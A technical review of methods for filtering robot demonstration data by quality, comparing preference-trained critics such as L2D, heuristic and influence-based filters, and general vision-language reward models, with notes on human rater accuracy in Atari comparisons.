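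Checkpoints simplify the pool in a similar way. They are all versions of one agent at different stages of training, so almost every difference between them tracks quality. In one test, Brown and colleagues ignored the returns and ranked the recordings by when the agent had produced them. For HalfCheetah, the resulting policies were about as good as those from the true ranking. Recording date is a much weaker indicator of quality in a pool from six human operators, each with their own habits.

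The running tasks also make it easier to learn a useful reward than Square does. A running body earns reward at every step, so almost any 50-step segment shows how well it runs. On Square, the grasp and the placement decide most of the outcome, and a segment of the arm moving through the air may reveal very little about either. All 300 Square recordings also end in success, whereas a pool of checkpoints can include both an agent that barely moves and one that runs well. Separating those two agents is much easier than telling a clean placement from a clumsy one.

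## Human demonstrations sorted by a preference-trained critic

People who record demonstrations differ in habits as well as skill. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, describe two operators putting a nut on a peg. One moves the arm across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moves down first and then across. Both routes work, but a learned reward can score one higher just because the better operators in the pool happen to prefer it.

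Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations in Robotic Manipulation* that skill also varies within a recording. Robomimic, the collection recorded by Mandlekar and colleagues, does not show this variation because its grades apply to operators, not recordings, so all 50 Square recordings from an experienced operator count as good. In *Learning from the Best*, Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026) sorted the 100 recordings from the two experienced operators by how closely the robot's hand followed a smooth curve. A policy trained on the top 50 succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 47% for one trained on the bottom 50.

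### How L2D scores a recording

Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested the five-step procedure on human data in *Learning to Discern*, more directly than any of the simulation studies did. Their method, L2D, uses a fixed pool of demonstrations and no practice in the environment.

L2D gets its comparisons from coarse grades. It starts with recordings labeled good, okay or bad, and treats any segment from a higher-graded recording as better than any segment from a lower-graded one. As in T-REX, some of these comparisons are wrong.

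1. It adds the position in the episode, $p_t = t/T$, to the observation at each step $t$ of a recording with $T$ steps. The same state can mean different things at different times. An empty gripper above the nut is normal early on, but near the end it probably means that the operator has dropped the nut.

2. It cuts the recordings into 48-step segments and trains an encoder, a network that turns each segment into a short list of numbers. Training uses triplets of segments: an anchor $a$, a segment $p$ that should land near it and a segment $n$ that should land further away. With $d$ for distance and $m$ for a fixed margin, the loss is

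$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big)$$

In some triplets, $a$ and $p$ come from different recordings of the same grade and $n$ comes from another grade. In others, $a$ and $p$ are both opening segments or both closing segments, from recordings of any grade, and $n$ comes from a different part of the task. Every Square recording ends with the nut going onto the rod, so the second kind of triplet discourages the encoder from telling people apart by how they finish.

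3. A second network, the critic, gives each encoded segment a single number. L2D trains it with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of segments from different grades.

4. L2D fits a Gaussian mixture to the critic's numbers, with one bell curve for each grade. A new segment gets the grade whose curve makes its number most likely.

5. The segments of a recording then vote. The recording's score is the share of its segments that received the grade good, and the 50 recordings with the highest scores become the training set.

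The vote limits how much one segment can lower a recording's score. If nine of ten segments look good and the tenth is a terrible fumble, the recording scores 0.9, whereas a sum of rewards might rank it near the bottom. But the vote also counts a dropped nut and a slight wobble equally if both segments fall outside the good curve.

### The Square experiment

Kuhar and colleagues split the 300 Square recordings into 150 with known grades and 150 to sort, 50 of which were good. They split them in two ways. With familiar operators, all six people contributed equally to both halves. With unseen operators, three people, one from each grade, supplied the graded half, and the other three supplied the recordings to sort.

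The table gives the results for unseen operators. The researchers trained a policy with memory by behavior cloning on the 50 recordings each method chose. The plain preference score is adapted from T-REX. The contrastive method uses only an encoder and picks recordings by their similarity to graded ones. ELICIT, from Gandhi and colleagues, compares recordings with an expert policy.

| Selection method | Good | Okay | Bad | Policy's success rate |
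|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| Contrastive | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.36 |
| ELICIT | 23 | 20 | 7 | 0.38 |
| Plain preference score | 27 | 20 | 3 | 0.38 |
| L2D | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0.44 |
| Oracle selection | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |

L2D achieved 92% of oracle selection's improvement over random choice, and the plain preference score achieved 69%. Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding bad recordings. The plain score selected 13 fewer bad recordings than random choice and raised the success rate by 18 percentage points. L2D selected as many bad recordings as the plain score but replaced 12 okay ones with good ones, which added only 6 points.

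That 6-point lead is weaker evidence than the 12 extra good recordings, because the contrastive method and ELICIT chose identical mixes of grades and their policies still differed by 2 points. Kuhar and colleagues also don't report how much results varied across training runs.

The experiment also compares only training sets of equal size. This is the right way to test a ranking, but a practitioner could use all the data. Mandlekar and colleagues found that the same kind of policy succeeded 78.0% of the time when trained on all 300 Square recordings and 66.0% when trained on the best 100. So on this pool, even a perfect filter by operator grade can do worse than no filter. L2D sorts human recordings well, but the experiment does not show that training on its selection works better than training on all the recordings.

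### Learning the person instead of the skill

L2D found 43 of the 50 good recordings when the operators were familiar and 39 when they were unseen. With familiar operators, a policy trained on L2D's 50 selections (43 good and 7 other recordings) plus the best 50 from the known half succeeded 66% of the time. Oracle selection also gave 66%, and random selection gave 44%. These success rates are higher than those in the table partly because the policies were trained on 100 recordings instead of 50.

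Because the grades belong to operators, a score could do well on familiar operators by recognising who was steering, without judging quality. The test with unseen operators rules out this shortcut. L2D found only four fewer good recordings with unseen operators than with familiar ones, a drop small enough to be chance. Kuhar and colleagues do not report how the plain preference score did with familiar operators. It found 27 good recordings with unseen operators, so finding about 40 with familiar ones would mean that it had mostly learned people's styles, while finding about 27 would mean that it was a weak score in both cases.

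In the training data for the unseen test, each grade came from exactly one person, which makes style very hard to separate from skill. Suppose the good operator always moves across and then down, and the bad one goes down first. The critic can distinguish them perfectly by their route, and will then reject a skilled newcomer who goes down first. Held-out comparisons among the same three people would not reveal this bias. Holding out all the data from some operators is a safer check.

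L2D's extra parts were meant to reduce this problem. Kuhar and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the critic's scores for the three grades on unseen operators. This distance is the average amount by which one set of scores must shift to match another. Summed over the three pairs of grades, it was 0.42 for the plain preference score. It rose to 0.96 with triplets based on grade, to 1.77 with the position in the episode, and to 1.87 with triplets based on openings and endings. These distances also grow if a network merely spreads its scores more widely, so they are less reliable than the count of good recordings.

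The large gain from position may have more to do with recording length than with context. Because $p_t$ runs from 0 to 1 over every recording, its rate of change indicates the recording's length. A 48-step segment covers 26% of a 185-step recording but only 13% of a 357-step one. Inexperienced operators in Robomimic take longer, including those the critic has never seen, so length would be a useful clue in both tests. The comparison doesn't include a method that ranks recordings by length alone, which would have shown how much L2D adds beyond that.

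The operators can also be split in eight ways that put one of each grade in the known half, and the researchers seem to have tried only one, since the counts in the table are whole numbers. With only three new people to sort, another split might give quite a different result.

### New recordings and physical robots

Kuhar and colleagues then collected new recordings from a varied group of operators for the Square task in simulation and two tasks on a physical arm. They trained each policy on the best recordings from the graded set plus recordings selected from the rest either by L2D or at random.

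| Task | Good recordings among those picked: random | L2D | Success rate: random | L2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (simulated) | 37% | 95% | 10% | 32% |
| Stack (physical) | 33% | 97% | 50% | 80% |
| Lift (physical) | 33% | 45% | 30% | 53% |

On Stack, the policy trained on random picks sometimes waved around above the target or dropped the cube from an unsafe height. But each policy had only ten trials, so the difference is eight successes against five. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The selection itself is much stronger evidence that L2D worked on Stack, because L2D sorted 100 recordings and almost everything it picked was good.

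On Lift, L2D did only slightly better than chance at finding good recordings, yet the policy's success rate rose by 23 percentage points. L2D may have avoided bad recordings and picked okay ones, which would fit the pattern on Square, but the results do not separate okay from bad. The grades also may not reflect what matters for lifting a cube. Part of the gain may be luck, which is hard to judge because Kuhar and colleagues do not give the number of trials for Lift. The critic also had less to learn from on Lift, with 60 graded recordings and 60 to sort, than on Stack, which may explain why it picked so poorly.

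### Filters that use no comparisons

A filter based on comparisons or grades needs someone to judge recordings. Several methods use cheaper information, or information about the policy itself.

**Who made each recording.** Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, need only the operators' identities. Their method, ILEED, assumes that everyone aims for the same best actions and that less skilled people hit them less precisely. It learns a policy and an expertise level $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1 for each operator $i$ at the same time. If the policy's action has a mean $\mu(s)$ and a spread $\sigma(s)$ in state $s$, operator $i$'s action follows

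$$a \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(s),\; \sigma(s)/\rho_i\big)$$

The full version mixes several such Gaussians and can let expertise vary with the state, although this did not help on human data. A low $\rho_i$ lets the model treat an odd action as noise instead of moving the policy towards it.

ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average across seven subsets of the Square recordings, compared with 61.6% for ordinary cloning with memory. Both reached 78.0% on the full pool. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by strength from their moves alone. But an operator who takes the same needless detour every time looks precise without being skilled, and a skilled operator with an unusual style may look noisy. In the familiar-operator test by Kuhar and colleagues, ILEED's policy succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 66% for L2D's.

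**A base operator.** ELICIT needs recordings from one trusted operator, and at least one compatible and one incompatible recording to set its thresholds. Gandhi and colleagues train five policies on the trusted recordings and judge each new action $a$ in state $s$ by its compatibility:

$$M(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 - \min\!\big((\pi_{\text{base}}(s) - a)^2/\lambda,\; 1\big) & \text{if novelty}(s) < \eta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

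Novelty is how much the five policies disagree. The filter therefore rejects unfamiliar actions in familiar states but accepts any action in a new state, where more variety is useful.

On Square, adding 50 recordings from the least compatible operator lowered the success rate from 38.7% to 27.3%, and filtering them brought it back to 37.3%. Filtering did not help in a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, where adding five recordings from one operator cut the success rate from 24.7% to 4.0%, and it stayed at 4.0% after filtering.

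Gandhi and colleagues also used the measure to guide people while they recorded. Four people taught a physical arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The base policy, which tilted the pan forwards, succeeded 60% of the time. Adding unguided recordings, some of which tilted the pan sideways, lowered this to 30%, while adding guided ones instead raised it to 85%. Everyone recorded without guidance first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

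Tilting sideways can be a good way to plate an egg, so choosing one style can help the policy even when the choice doesn't reflect skill. But it also makes the base operator's habits the standard. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first operator pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same.

S2I, from Chen and colleagues, needs three expert recordings. It cuts recordings wherever the gripper opens or closes or the arm nearly stops, then draws the path of each segment onto an image of its starting scene. From each expert recording, it makes 500 good examples by changing the viewpoint and 500 bad ones by adding noise or swapping in the wrong ending. It labels a new segment good if most of the examples most similar to it are good.

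S2I keeps the poor segments too, but repairs them. It finds a more direct path through the recorded positions and changes the actions at the skipped positions so that they lead back to that path. Across six small simulated datasets, the policy's success rate rose by an average of 21% relative to training on the original data.

Most of the improvement came from the repair. In a separate comparison, selecting good segments and discarding the rest improved the success rate by only 1.8%, while selection with repair improved it by 17%. Repairing every segment without selection lowered it by 27%, because good segments did not need the changes. Chen and colleagues also kept only recordings from operators graded better or okay, as a stand-in for a perfectly accurate L2D, and this lowered the success rate by 12%. That result is weak evidence about L2D's ranking, but it shows that discarding a third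 of a small dataset can hurt performance more than keeping the bad recordings.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* uses only the positions of the robot's hand. It splits the motion into frequencies with a Fourier transform, adds up the power at every frequency, and drops the recordings with the highest totals, on the assumption that corrections and tremors add high-frequency power. Removing half the data raised the average success rate over eight simulated tests from 58% to 74%, compared with 72% for oracle selection. When five older adults taught a physical robot to open a microwave, removing 40% of each person's recordings raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%.

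The explanation is doubtful, however. If $x_t$ is the hand's position at step $t$ and $X_k$ its Fourier transform at frequency $k$, Parseval's theorem gives

$$\sum_k |X_k|^2 = T \sum_t |x_t|^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the order of the steps, so shuffling them would turn a smooth path into abrupt jumps without changing the total. The total does depend on the number of steps. If two recordings stay at similar distances from the origin of the coordinates, one with 357 steps has about 3.7 times the total power of one with 185. Scaling the spectrum differently could remove the effect of length, but the total still would not measure smoothness. The filter may therefore work mainly because unskilled people take longer. The researchers compared it with path length and jerk, but not with duration.

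Kulkarni and colleagues use both the shape of the spectrum, rather than its total, and the distance from a smooth path. On Transport, a task in which two simulated arms pass a hammer between them, a policy trained on 50 of the 300 recordings, selected with the spectral measure, succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy trained on all 300. They acknowledge that a smooth recording can be a poor demonstration.

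**The policy's own results.** CUPID needs the most information: a trained policy and the outcomes of its attempts, 100 in simulation or 25 on a physical robot. Agia and colleagues estimate the value of a demonstration $\xi$ as

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is one of the policy's attempts, $H$ is its length, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. $I$ estimates how much the probability of the policy's action $a'$ in state $s'$ would rise if the recorded step $(s,a)$ were given extra weight. A demonstration gets a high value if it makes actions from successful attempts more likely and a low value if it makes actions from failures more likely.

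CUPID can reveal problems that no judge could see in the recordings. In one test, a physical robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest lifted it. The researchers then changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding failed, and the original policy failed every time. Filtering or selecting demonstrations with CUPID gave policies that succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Filters based on motion quality kept too many sliding demonstrations because sliding looked more consistent. Filtering by a preference score would probably have kept too many as well if judges had preferred the smoother motion.

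CUPID did much worse in the tests in *An Efficient Metric*, averaging a 53% success rate, compared with 58% for unfiltered data. Its estimates depend on the policy's attempts, which may not be informative enough when the policy is very poor.

On Square, few of these filters improve on the whole pool. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any recording made the policy worse. With object positions as input, the power-spectrum filter reached 90%, compared with 87% for all the data, but the difference was no larger than the variation between training runs. Oracle selection reached 85% in the same test. Kulkarni and colleagues got 75% with their best 50 recordings and 76% with all 300. The power-spectrum filter helped much more on demonstrations that 15 untrained people recorded in simulation, raising the success rate from 44% to 79% on Square and from 31% to 86% on moving a can.

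## General-purpose robot reward models used as filters

Most of the filters in the previous section needed something specific to the task, such as graded recordings, a trusted operator or a trained policy's own attempts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to build large models that score video of many tasks. The user supplies a recording and a written instruction such as "open the red drawer", and the model returns a number for each moment of the video. These systems start from vision-language models, which are networks that take in images and text and have already learned to recognize things like drawers and grippers from huge general datasets.

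With a general-purpose reward model, others have already done steps 2 and 3 of the five-step procedure on other robots, so the user starts at step 4 and scores the pool. This saves a great deal of labour, but perhaps no judge has ever looked at a recording from this pool, in which case nobody has checked that the score suits it.

The models differ mainly in what they learn from. *Robometer* (Liang and colleagues) learns partly from comparisons between recordings. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) learns from labels for the stage of a task and the progress within it. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is trained to predict how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Two other methods involve no reward training. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to the word "True", while *D&A* (Memmel,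 Yin and colleagues, 2026) has such a model describe the video before it estimates progress.

Only Robometer learns any of its reward from comparisons. The other four still test the last steps of the procedure, because a selection rule works the same way regardless of where the scores come from.

### Robometer's training objective

Robometer starts from a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. Each training example for comparisons contains an instruction and two videos. For every frame of the first video, the network estimates progress and the chance that the task is complete. It also gives one answer about which video carries out the instruction better. The loss adds the three parts with equal weight:

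$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{prog}} + L_{\text{succ}}$$

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss on comparisons, but a separate output computes the predicted probability from both videos at once, whereas the Bradley–Terry model computes it from the difference between two scores. The comparisons therefore affect the progress scores only through the layers that the outputs share, and the predicted preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

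The second part trains the progress estimate. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the label for frame $t$ is $t/T$. The third part trains the success estimate, with a label of 1 for the final frame and 0 for the others.

A program, rather than a person, labels every comparison. It pairs a successful recording with a failed one of the same task, or two recordings with different progress labels, and marks the one that got further as better. It also pairs recordings of different tasks and picks the one that matches the instruction. It also compares part of a successful recording with the same part played backwards and picks the forward version.

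Liang and colleagues tested the resulting model on 976 recordings from six robot set-ups at three universities, all outside the training data. They measured ranking with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Training on progress labels alone gave 0.31. Adding generated comparisons raised this to 0.54 even without failed recordings in the training data, and including those recordings raised it to 0.64.

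A $\tau$ of 0.64 means that about 82% of pairs are in the right order, if there are no ties. In a direct test, Robometer chose the better recording in 82.5% of pairs that differed in quality and the matching recording in 97.6% of pairs from different tasks. It is much better at recognising which task a robot is doing than at judging how well the robot does it.

### Choosing 100 segments out of 615

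The filtering experiment tests both abilities. Liang and colleagues used 50 "play" recordings from a two-armed robot, each containing five tasks in random order, such as stirring a pot and unzipping a pencil case. A program cut the recordings wherever the arms' speed or the grippers' state suggested a new step. This gave 615 segments, or about 123 per task if the tasks contributed equally. For each instruction, the researchers kept the 100 segments that Robometer ranked highest.

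They ranked the segments in two ways. The first used the correlation between predicted progress and time within the segment. This measures only how steadily predicted progress rises, so a segment that goes smoothly from 0.1 to 0.2 scores as highly as one that goes smoothly from 0 to 1. The second had the model compare all 188,805 pairs of segments and ranked the segments by how many comparisons they won.

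The researchers then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained robot policy, on the chosen segments for two of the tasks, stirring the pot and opening the drawer. Over 20 trials per policy, the policies trained on segments chosen by Robometer succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on segments chosen by the best competing method. The competing methods had also found many segments of the right task, but more of those segments were failed or clumsy attempts.

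That ratio is large partly because the competing policies rarely succeeded. Liang and colleagues counted only complete successes, and policies from one competing method often reached the drawer but failed to open it. The comparison was with other automatic retrieval methods, so it does not show how close Robometer came to oracle selection.

A smaller test is more informative about quality because the researchers knew the labels. For each of two tasks, they mixed three successful recordings, two partly successful ones and two failures with recordings of other tasks, and each method had to pick five. Ranking by predicted progress chose all three successes and both partial successes for each task. Ranking by pairwise wins did the same for the drawer task but included one failure for the pencil case task. SigLIP, which only measures how well an image matches a text, found two of the three successes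 in each task, so Robometer's advantage over it was one or two recordings per task.

### SARM: weighting actions by predicted progress

The label $t/T$ assumes that a task advances at a constant rate. In folding a T-shirt, one operator may flatten the cloth in two movements and another in ten. Chen and colleagues found that a fully flattened shirt could then receive a progress label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. For SARM, annotators instead marked the frames where each stage of a demonstration starts and ends. If stage $k$ runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, and takes an average share $\bar\alpha_k$ of the time across all demonstrations, the label for a frame $t$ within it is

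$$y_t = \sum_{j<k} \bar\alpha_j + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t - s_k}{e_k - s_k}$$

With SARM's stage-based labels, a shirt at the end of the flattening stage gets the same label however long the flattening took. These labels make SARM less general than the other models, because someone has to define and mark the stages of each new task. The T-shirt model used 700 annotated demonstrations.

SARM supplies a weight for each short run of actions, called a chunk. If $\phi_t$ is the predicted progress at time $t$ and a chunk lasts $\Delta$ steps, the gain is $\hat g = \phi_{t+\Delta} - \phi_t$. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the running average and standard deviation of the gains, and $\kappa$ for a threshold, the weight is

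$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat g < 0 \\ \text{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{\hat g - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\, 0,\, 1\right) & 0 \le \hat g \le \kappa \\ 1 & \hat g > \kappa \end{cases}$$

where clip limits the value to between 0 and 1. Suppose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.01 and $\kappa$ is 0.025. A chunk with an average gain gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a gain of 0.02 gets 0.75. A chunk in which the arm makes no visible progress still gets 0.25, which protects some of the preparatory movements that a strict filter would delete. Any chunk that undoes progress gets nothing.

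Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding with a two-armed robot and fine-tuned $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, in four ways. The table shows how many of 12 trials succeeded at the end of training.

| Training data | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 | 0 |
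| All 200 hours, weights from an older reward model | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weights from SARM | 10 | 8 |

The first and last rows use the same recordings, so the weights account for the difference, which is far too large to be luck. The second row filters by recording length alone, a control that was missing from the tests of L2D. Length was enough to identify useful recordings of folding a flat shirt, but not a crumpled one. The two-minute limit may have failed on crumpled shirts because it removed 90% of the data. Demonstrations from a crumpled start took one to three minutes, so the limit probably removed recordings of the shirts that were hardest to flatten.

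The third row uses ReWiND, an earlier model trained on labels based on elapsed time. When Chen and colleagues had both models sort 36 robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, SARM got 35 right and ReWiND got 27. With 12 trials each, a difference of eight successes to three would arise by chance about one time in ten. But policies trained with SARM's weights also did better on the flattened shirt, and on both tasks halfway through training, so the more accurate reward model probably did produce the better policy.

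### Tracking progress is easier than ranking recordings

Measuring a reward model's error on good demonstrations is a standard test, but it can mislead. When Chen and colleagues trained SARM without rewound videos, this error fell slightly, from 0.009 to 0.008, but the model now sorted only 30 of the 36 robot attempts correctly because it scored failures too highly.

The same thing happened with Robometer. On successful recordings, the version trained only on progress labels had a correlation of 0.93 between predicted progress and time, against 0.94 for the full model, but its $\tau$ was less than half the full model's. Progress and time rise together in a successful recording, so a model can get a high correlation by estimating how much of the video has passed. A model used as a filter also has to detect when progress doesn't rise with time.

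Huang and colleagues designed RynnValue to address this problem. Their labels are the seconds left until the task is complete, which a program can compute from timestamps and the task's end time. They therefore needed no comparisons and could use more than 7,000 hours of robot, simulated and first-person human video. To stop the model from inferring the time left from a frame's position in the sequence, they chose frames at irregular intervals and shuffled their order during training. On Robometer's test recordings, RynnValue reached a $\tau$ of 0.704. It reached only 0.159 without shuffling and 0.207 with evenly spaced frames.

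RynnValue's score is the negative of the predicted time remaining, so a segment shows positive progress if the predicted time remaining is shorter at its end than at its start. Huang and colleagues pooled demonstrations of four tasks on a two-armed robot, used the model to discard low-quality segments, and trained one policy on the rest. They ran 20 trials per task.

| Task | All segments | Filtered |
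|---|---|---|
| Putting bread in a basket | 30% | 70% |
| Serving a steak with a spatula | 70% | 75% |
| Moving a box with both arms | 0% | 25% |
| Putting a box in a drawer | 40% | 0% |
| Average | 35.0% | 42.5% |

The rise in the average is small enough to be chance, and it combines large changes in opposite directions on different tasks, so it is a poor guide to whether such a filter is safe for any one task. The drop from eight successes to none on the drawer task is very unlikely to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model's third-person cameras could not show whether the grasp was stable or the box lined up with the drawer, so the filter removed segments that the policy needed.

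The same model was much more useful on the drawer task as a reward for offline reinforcement learning, where the policy succeeded 90% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because that policy learned only the drawer task and its reward included a person's label for whether each attempt succeeded. Still, offline reinforcement learning kept every recording, so a segment the model underrated could lose influence without being removed from the data.

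### Models with no reward training

TOPReward shows a vision-language model the video up to time $t$, states that the robot in it completes the task, and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log-probability of the answer "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Chen, Harrison and colleagues weight each step of a demonstration by $\min(e^{0.2(r_t - r_{t'})},\, 2)$, where $r_t - r_{t'}$ is the change in this score since an earlier moment $t'$. The weight is the fifth root of the ratio of the later probability to the earlier one, capped at 2. The probability has to rise 32-fold to double a step's weight, so the method adjusts the data gently, and it removes nothing.

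The evaluation covered six tasks on a small single-arm robot, with 50 demonstrations per task and ten trials per policy. With partial credit for completed subtasks, the weighted policies scored a total of 40.7 out of 60, versus 28.7 for plain behavior cloning. The difference on any one task could be due to chance, but the weighted policy did better on all six.

Memmel and colleagues point out that asking a model directly about progress suggests the answer to it. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding" it. The model wrote a program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames, so any movement counted as progress.

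The D&A method separates description from judgment. The first request asks the model to list the objects in the scene. The second asks for a description of each frame and does not mention the task. The third supplies only this text and the instruction. It asks what the scene would look like if the task were complete, and then asks for a completion percentage at each frame. On Robometer's test recordings, D&A raised $\tau$ to 0.626, from 0.486 when the same underlying model was asked directly. It cost between 1.5 and 6 cents per recording, or at most $18 for a pool of 300.

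D&A also benefits immediately from better underlying models. With GPT-6 Astra its $\tau$ on those recordings was 0.714, above both Robometer and RynnValue.

### A test on demonstrations that all succeed

Memmel and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to filtering a pool for skill. A two-armed robot had to nudge a particular book out of a row, grasp it and put it on the table. The pool had 50 optimal demonstrations and 100 suboptimal ones, in which the operator nudged or pulled out other books but eventually finished the task. The researchers scored each chunk of actions by its gain in predicted progress, kept the top 35% of chunks from the whole pool, and fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on them.

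In successful attempts, the policy trained on D&A's selection took 18.8 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.8). The policy trained on the full pool took 28.5 seconds (standard deviation 9.2) because it often copied the unnecessary moves. The full-pool policy's success rate was competitive, so selection mainly improved speed and consistency. Because these times exclude failed attempts, a policy that failed on its slowest attempts would also look fast by this measure.

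Filtering with Robometer or TOPReward worked poorly. Both gave similar scores to optimal and suboptimal chunks, so the top 35% was not much better than the rest. Memmel and colleagues also tested a task where the data pool included outright failures. There, policies that used either model's scores made better use of the weak data than plain cloning did. Pulling out the wrong book and then the right one is harder to detect than an outright failure, because the recording still ends in success.

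The researchers tested their own method on a task they chose, but four of them also worked on Robometer, so they had less reason than most to make Robometer look bad. The 50 optimal demonstrations make up a third of the pool, close to the 35% that the filter kept, so a policy cloned from only those 50 would show how close D&A comes to oracle selection.

Results across these papers often depend on who ran the test. On the TOPReward team's recordings, TOPReward's correlation with time was 0.94 and Robometer's was 0.86, and the two distinguished successes from failures about equally well. In Liang and colleagues' ranking test, Robometer's $\tau$ was 0.64 and TOPReward's was 0.13. Part of the difference comes from the choice of measure, since the correlations with time describe progress within successful recordings and $\tau$ describes the order between recordings. A user would do better to check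 the ranking against a few dozen graded recordings from their own pool than to rely on these comparisons.

### Why success and quality differ

*RoboFailAtlas* contains 124,354 simulated attempts by a robot policy at 85 tasks. Detailed annotations for 29,500 of them record whether the attempt finally succeeded separately from any local failures along the way, and note whether the robot recovered. In one example, the gripper slips off a microwave handle, but the robot tries again and opens the door, so the attempt counts as a complete success.

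A filter that uses only the final outcome or the final level of progress gives both attempts the same score, since both end at 100%. Scoring chunks by their gain in progress can separate the two attempts, because progress falls or stalls at the slip. SARM's rule would keep the useful part of a recovery by giving little or no weight to the slip and more to the successful retry.

That works only if the slip appears in the frames the model receives. D&A typically uses about eight frames per video, so the frames from a 28-second attempt are four seconds apart, which is long enough for a slip and a new grasp to happen between them. Robometer also trains on eight frames per recording, which hides duration, one of the clearest differences between the experienced and inexperienced operators on Square.

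A reward model can have trouble recognising even success in an unfamiliar setting. On the simulated attempts in *RoboFailAtlas*, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 75% of the time. A model trained on that dataset did so more than 99% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether local failures add information beyond progress and success. They trained policies with reinforcement learning on five simulated tasks, using a reward for progress and success minus a penalty for predicted failures. The policies succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with about 40% without the penalty. This result comes from optimising a reward, so the same penalty might not improve a filter. The model was also least reliable at predicting whether the robot had recovered, with an F1 of 0.76 compared with 0.94 for the type of failure. A filter would need that prediction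 to distinguish a useful recovery from a failure the robot never corrected.

### What generated preferences inherit

Comparisons that a program generates from progress scores, acting as a scripted judge, are only as good as those scores. Suppose an expert grasps the nut at step 60 of 185, where the progress label $t/T$ is 0.32. A slower operator grasps the nut, drops it, and grasps it again at step 250 of 357, where the label is 0.70. The nut is in the gripper at both moments, but the program would rank the second higher, and a reward fitted to many such comparisons would favour late grasps.

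Generating more comparisons from the progress scores does not correct errors in the scores, because each new comparison repeats them. Testing on held-out comparisons does not reveal these errors either, because a reward that predicts 99% of the held-out answers has reproduced the scores almost perfectly, including their errors.

Robometer avoids the worst of this by ordering two recordings by their final progress. But two successful demonstrations both have a final progress of 1, so final progress cannot be used to rank them. Robometer would generate no comparisons of quality from the 44,850 possible pairs in the Square pool. The model could still learn something from the other kinds of pair, since a fumble may look a little like a rewound video. But rewinding also introduces a bias, because some tasks require the arm to back away and approach again.

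The generated comparisons nevertheless improved Robometer's ranking considerably, because they added assumptions missing from the progress labels, such as that doing the wrong task should get no reward and that undoing work is bad. These assumptions are most useful for separating success from failure. To learn which of two successful recordings shows more skill, the model needs a judgment from someone who has watched both.

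## How reliably people compare trajectories

A person can watch two recordings and still judge the worse one to be better. Brown and colleagues knew the true returns of the Atari recordings from their T-REX experiments, and measured how often this happens by showing the recordings to paid raters.

### Paid raters on Atari games

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged all 66 pairs of recordings for each game. They read a short description of the game's goal, watched the two recordings side by side, and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers per pair and used the most common one. They dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game.

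Many answers were still wrong after this cleaning. Brown and colleagues report that agreement with the true order ranged from 63% to 88%, but their full results list 58.6% for Enduro.

| Game | Pairs in the right order | Best demonstration | Policy from the true ranking | Policy from the raters' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221 | 253 |
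| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

The policies trained on the raters' answers beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. The raters' accuracy didn't reliably predict which five, since the policy for Pong failed even though they were 80% accurate, while the one for Beam Rider succeeded with 63%. On Enduro, the raters judged 34 of 58 pairs correctly, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and the policy scored zero. These results measure policies trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether a reward learned from the same answers would have ranked the best demonstrations highest.

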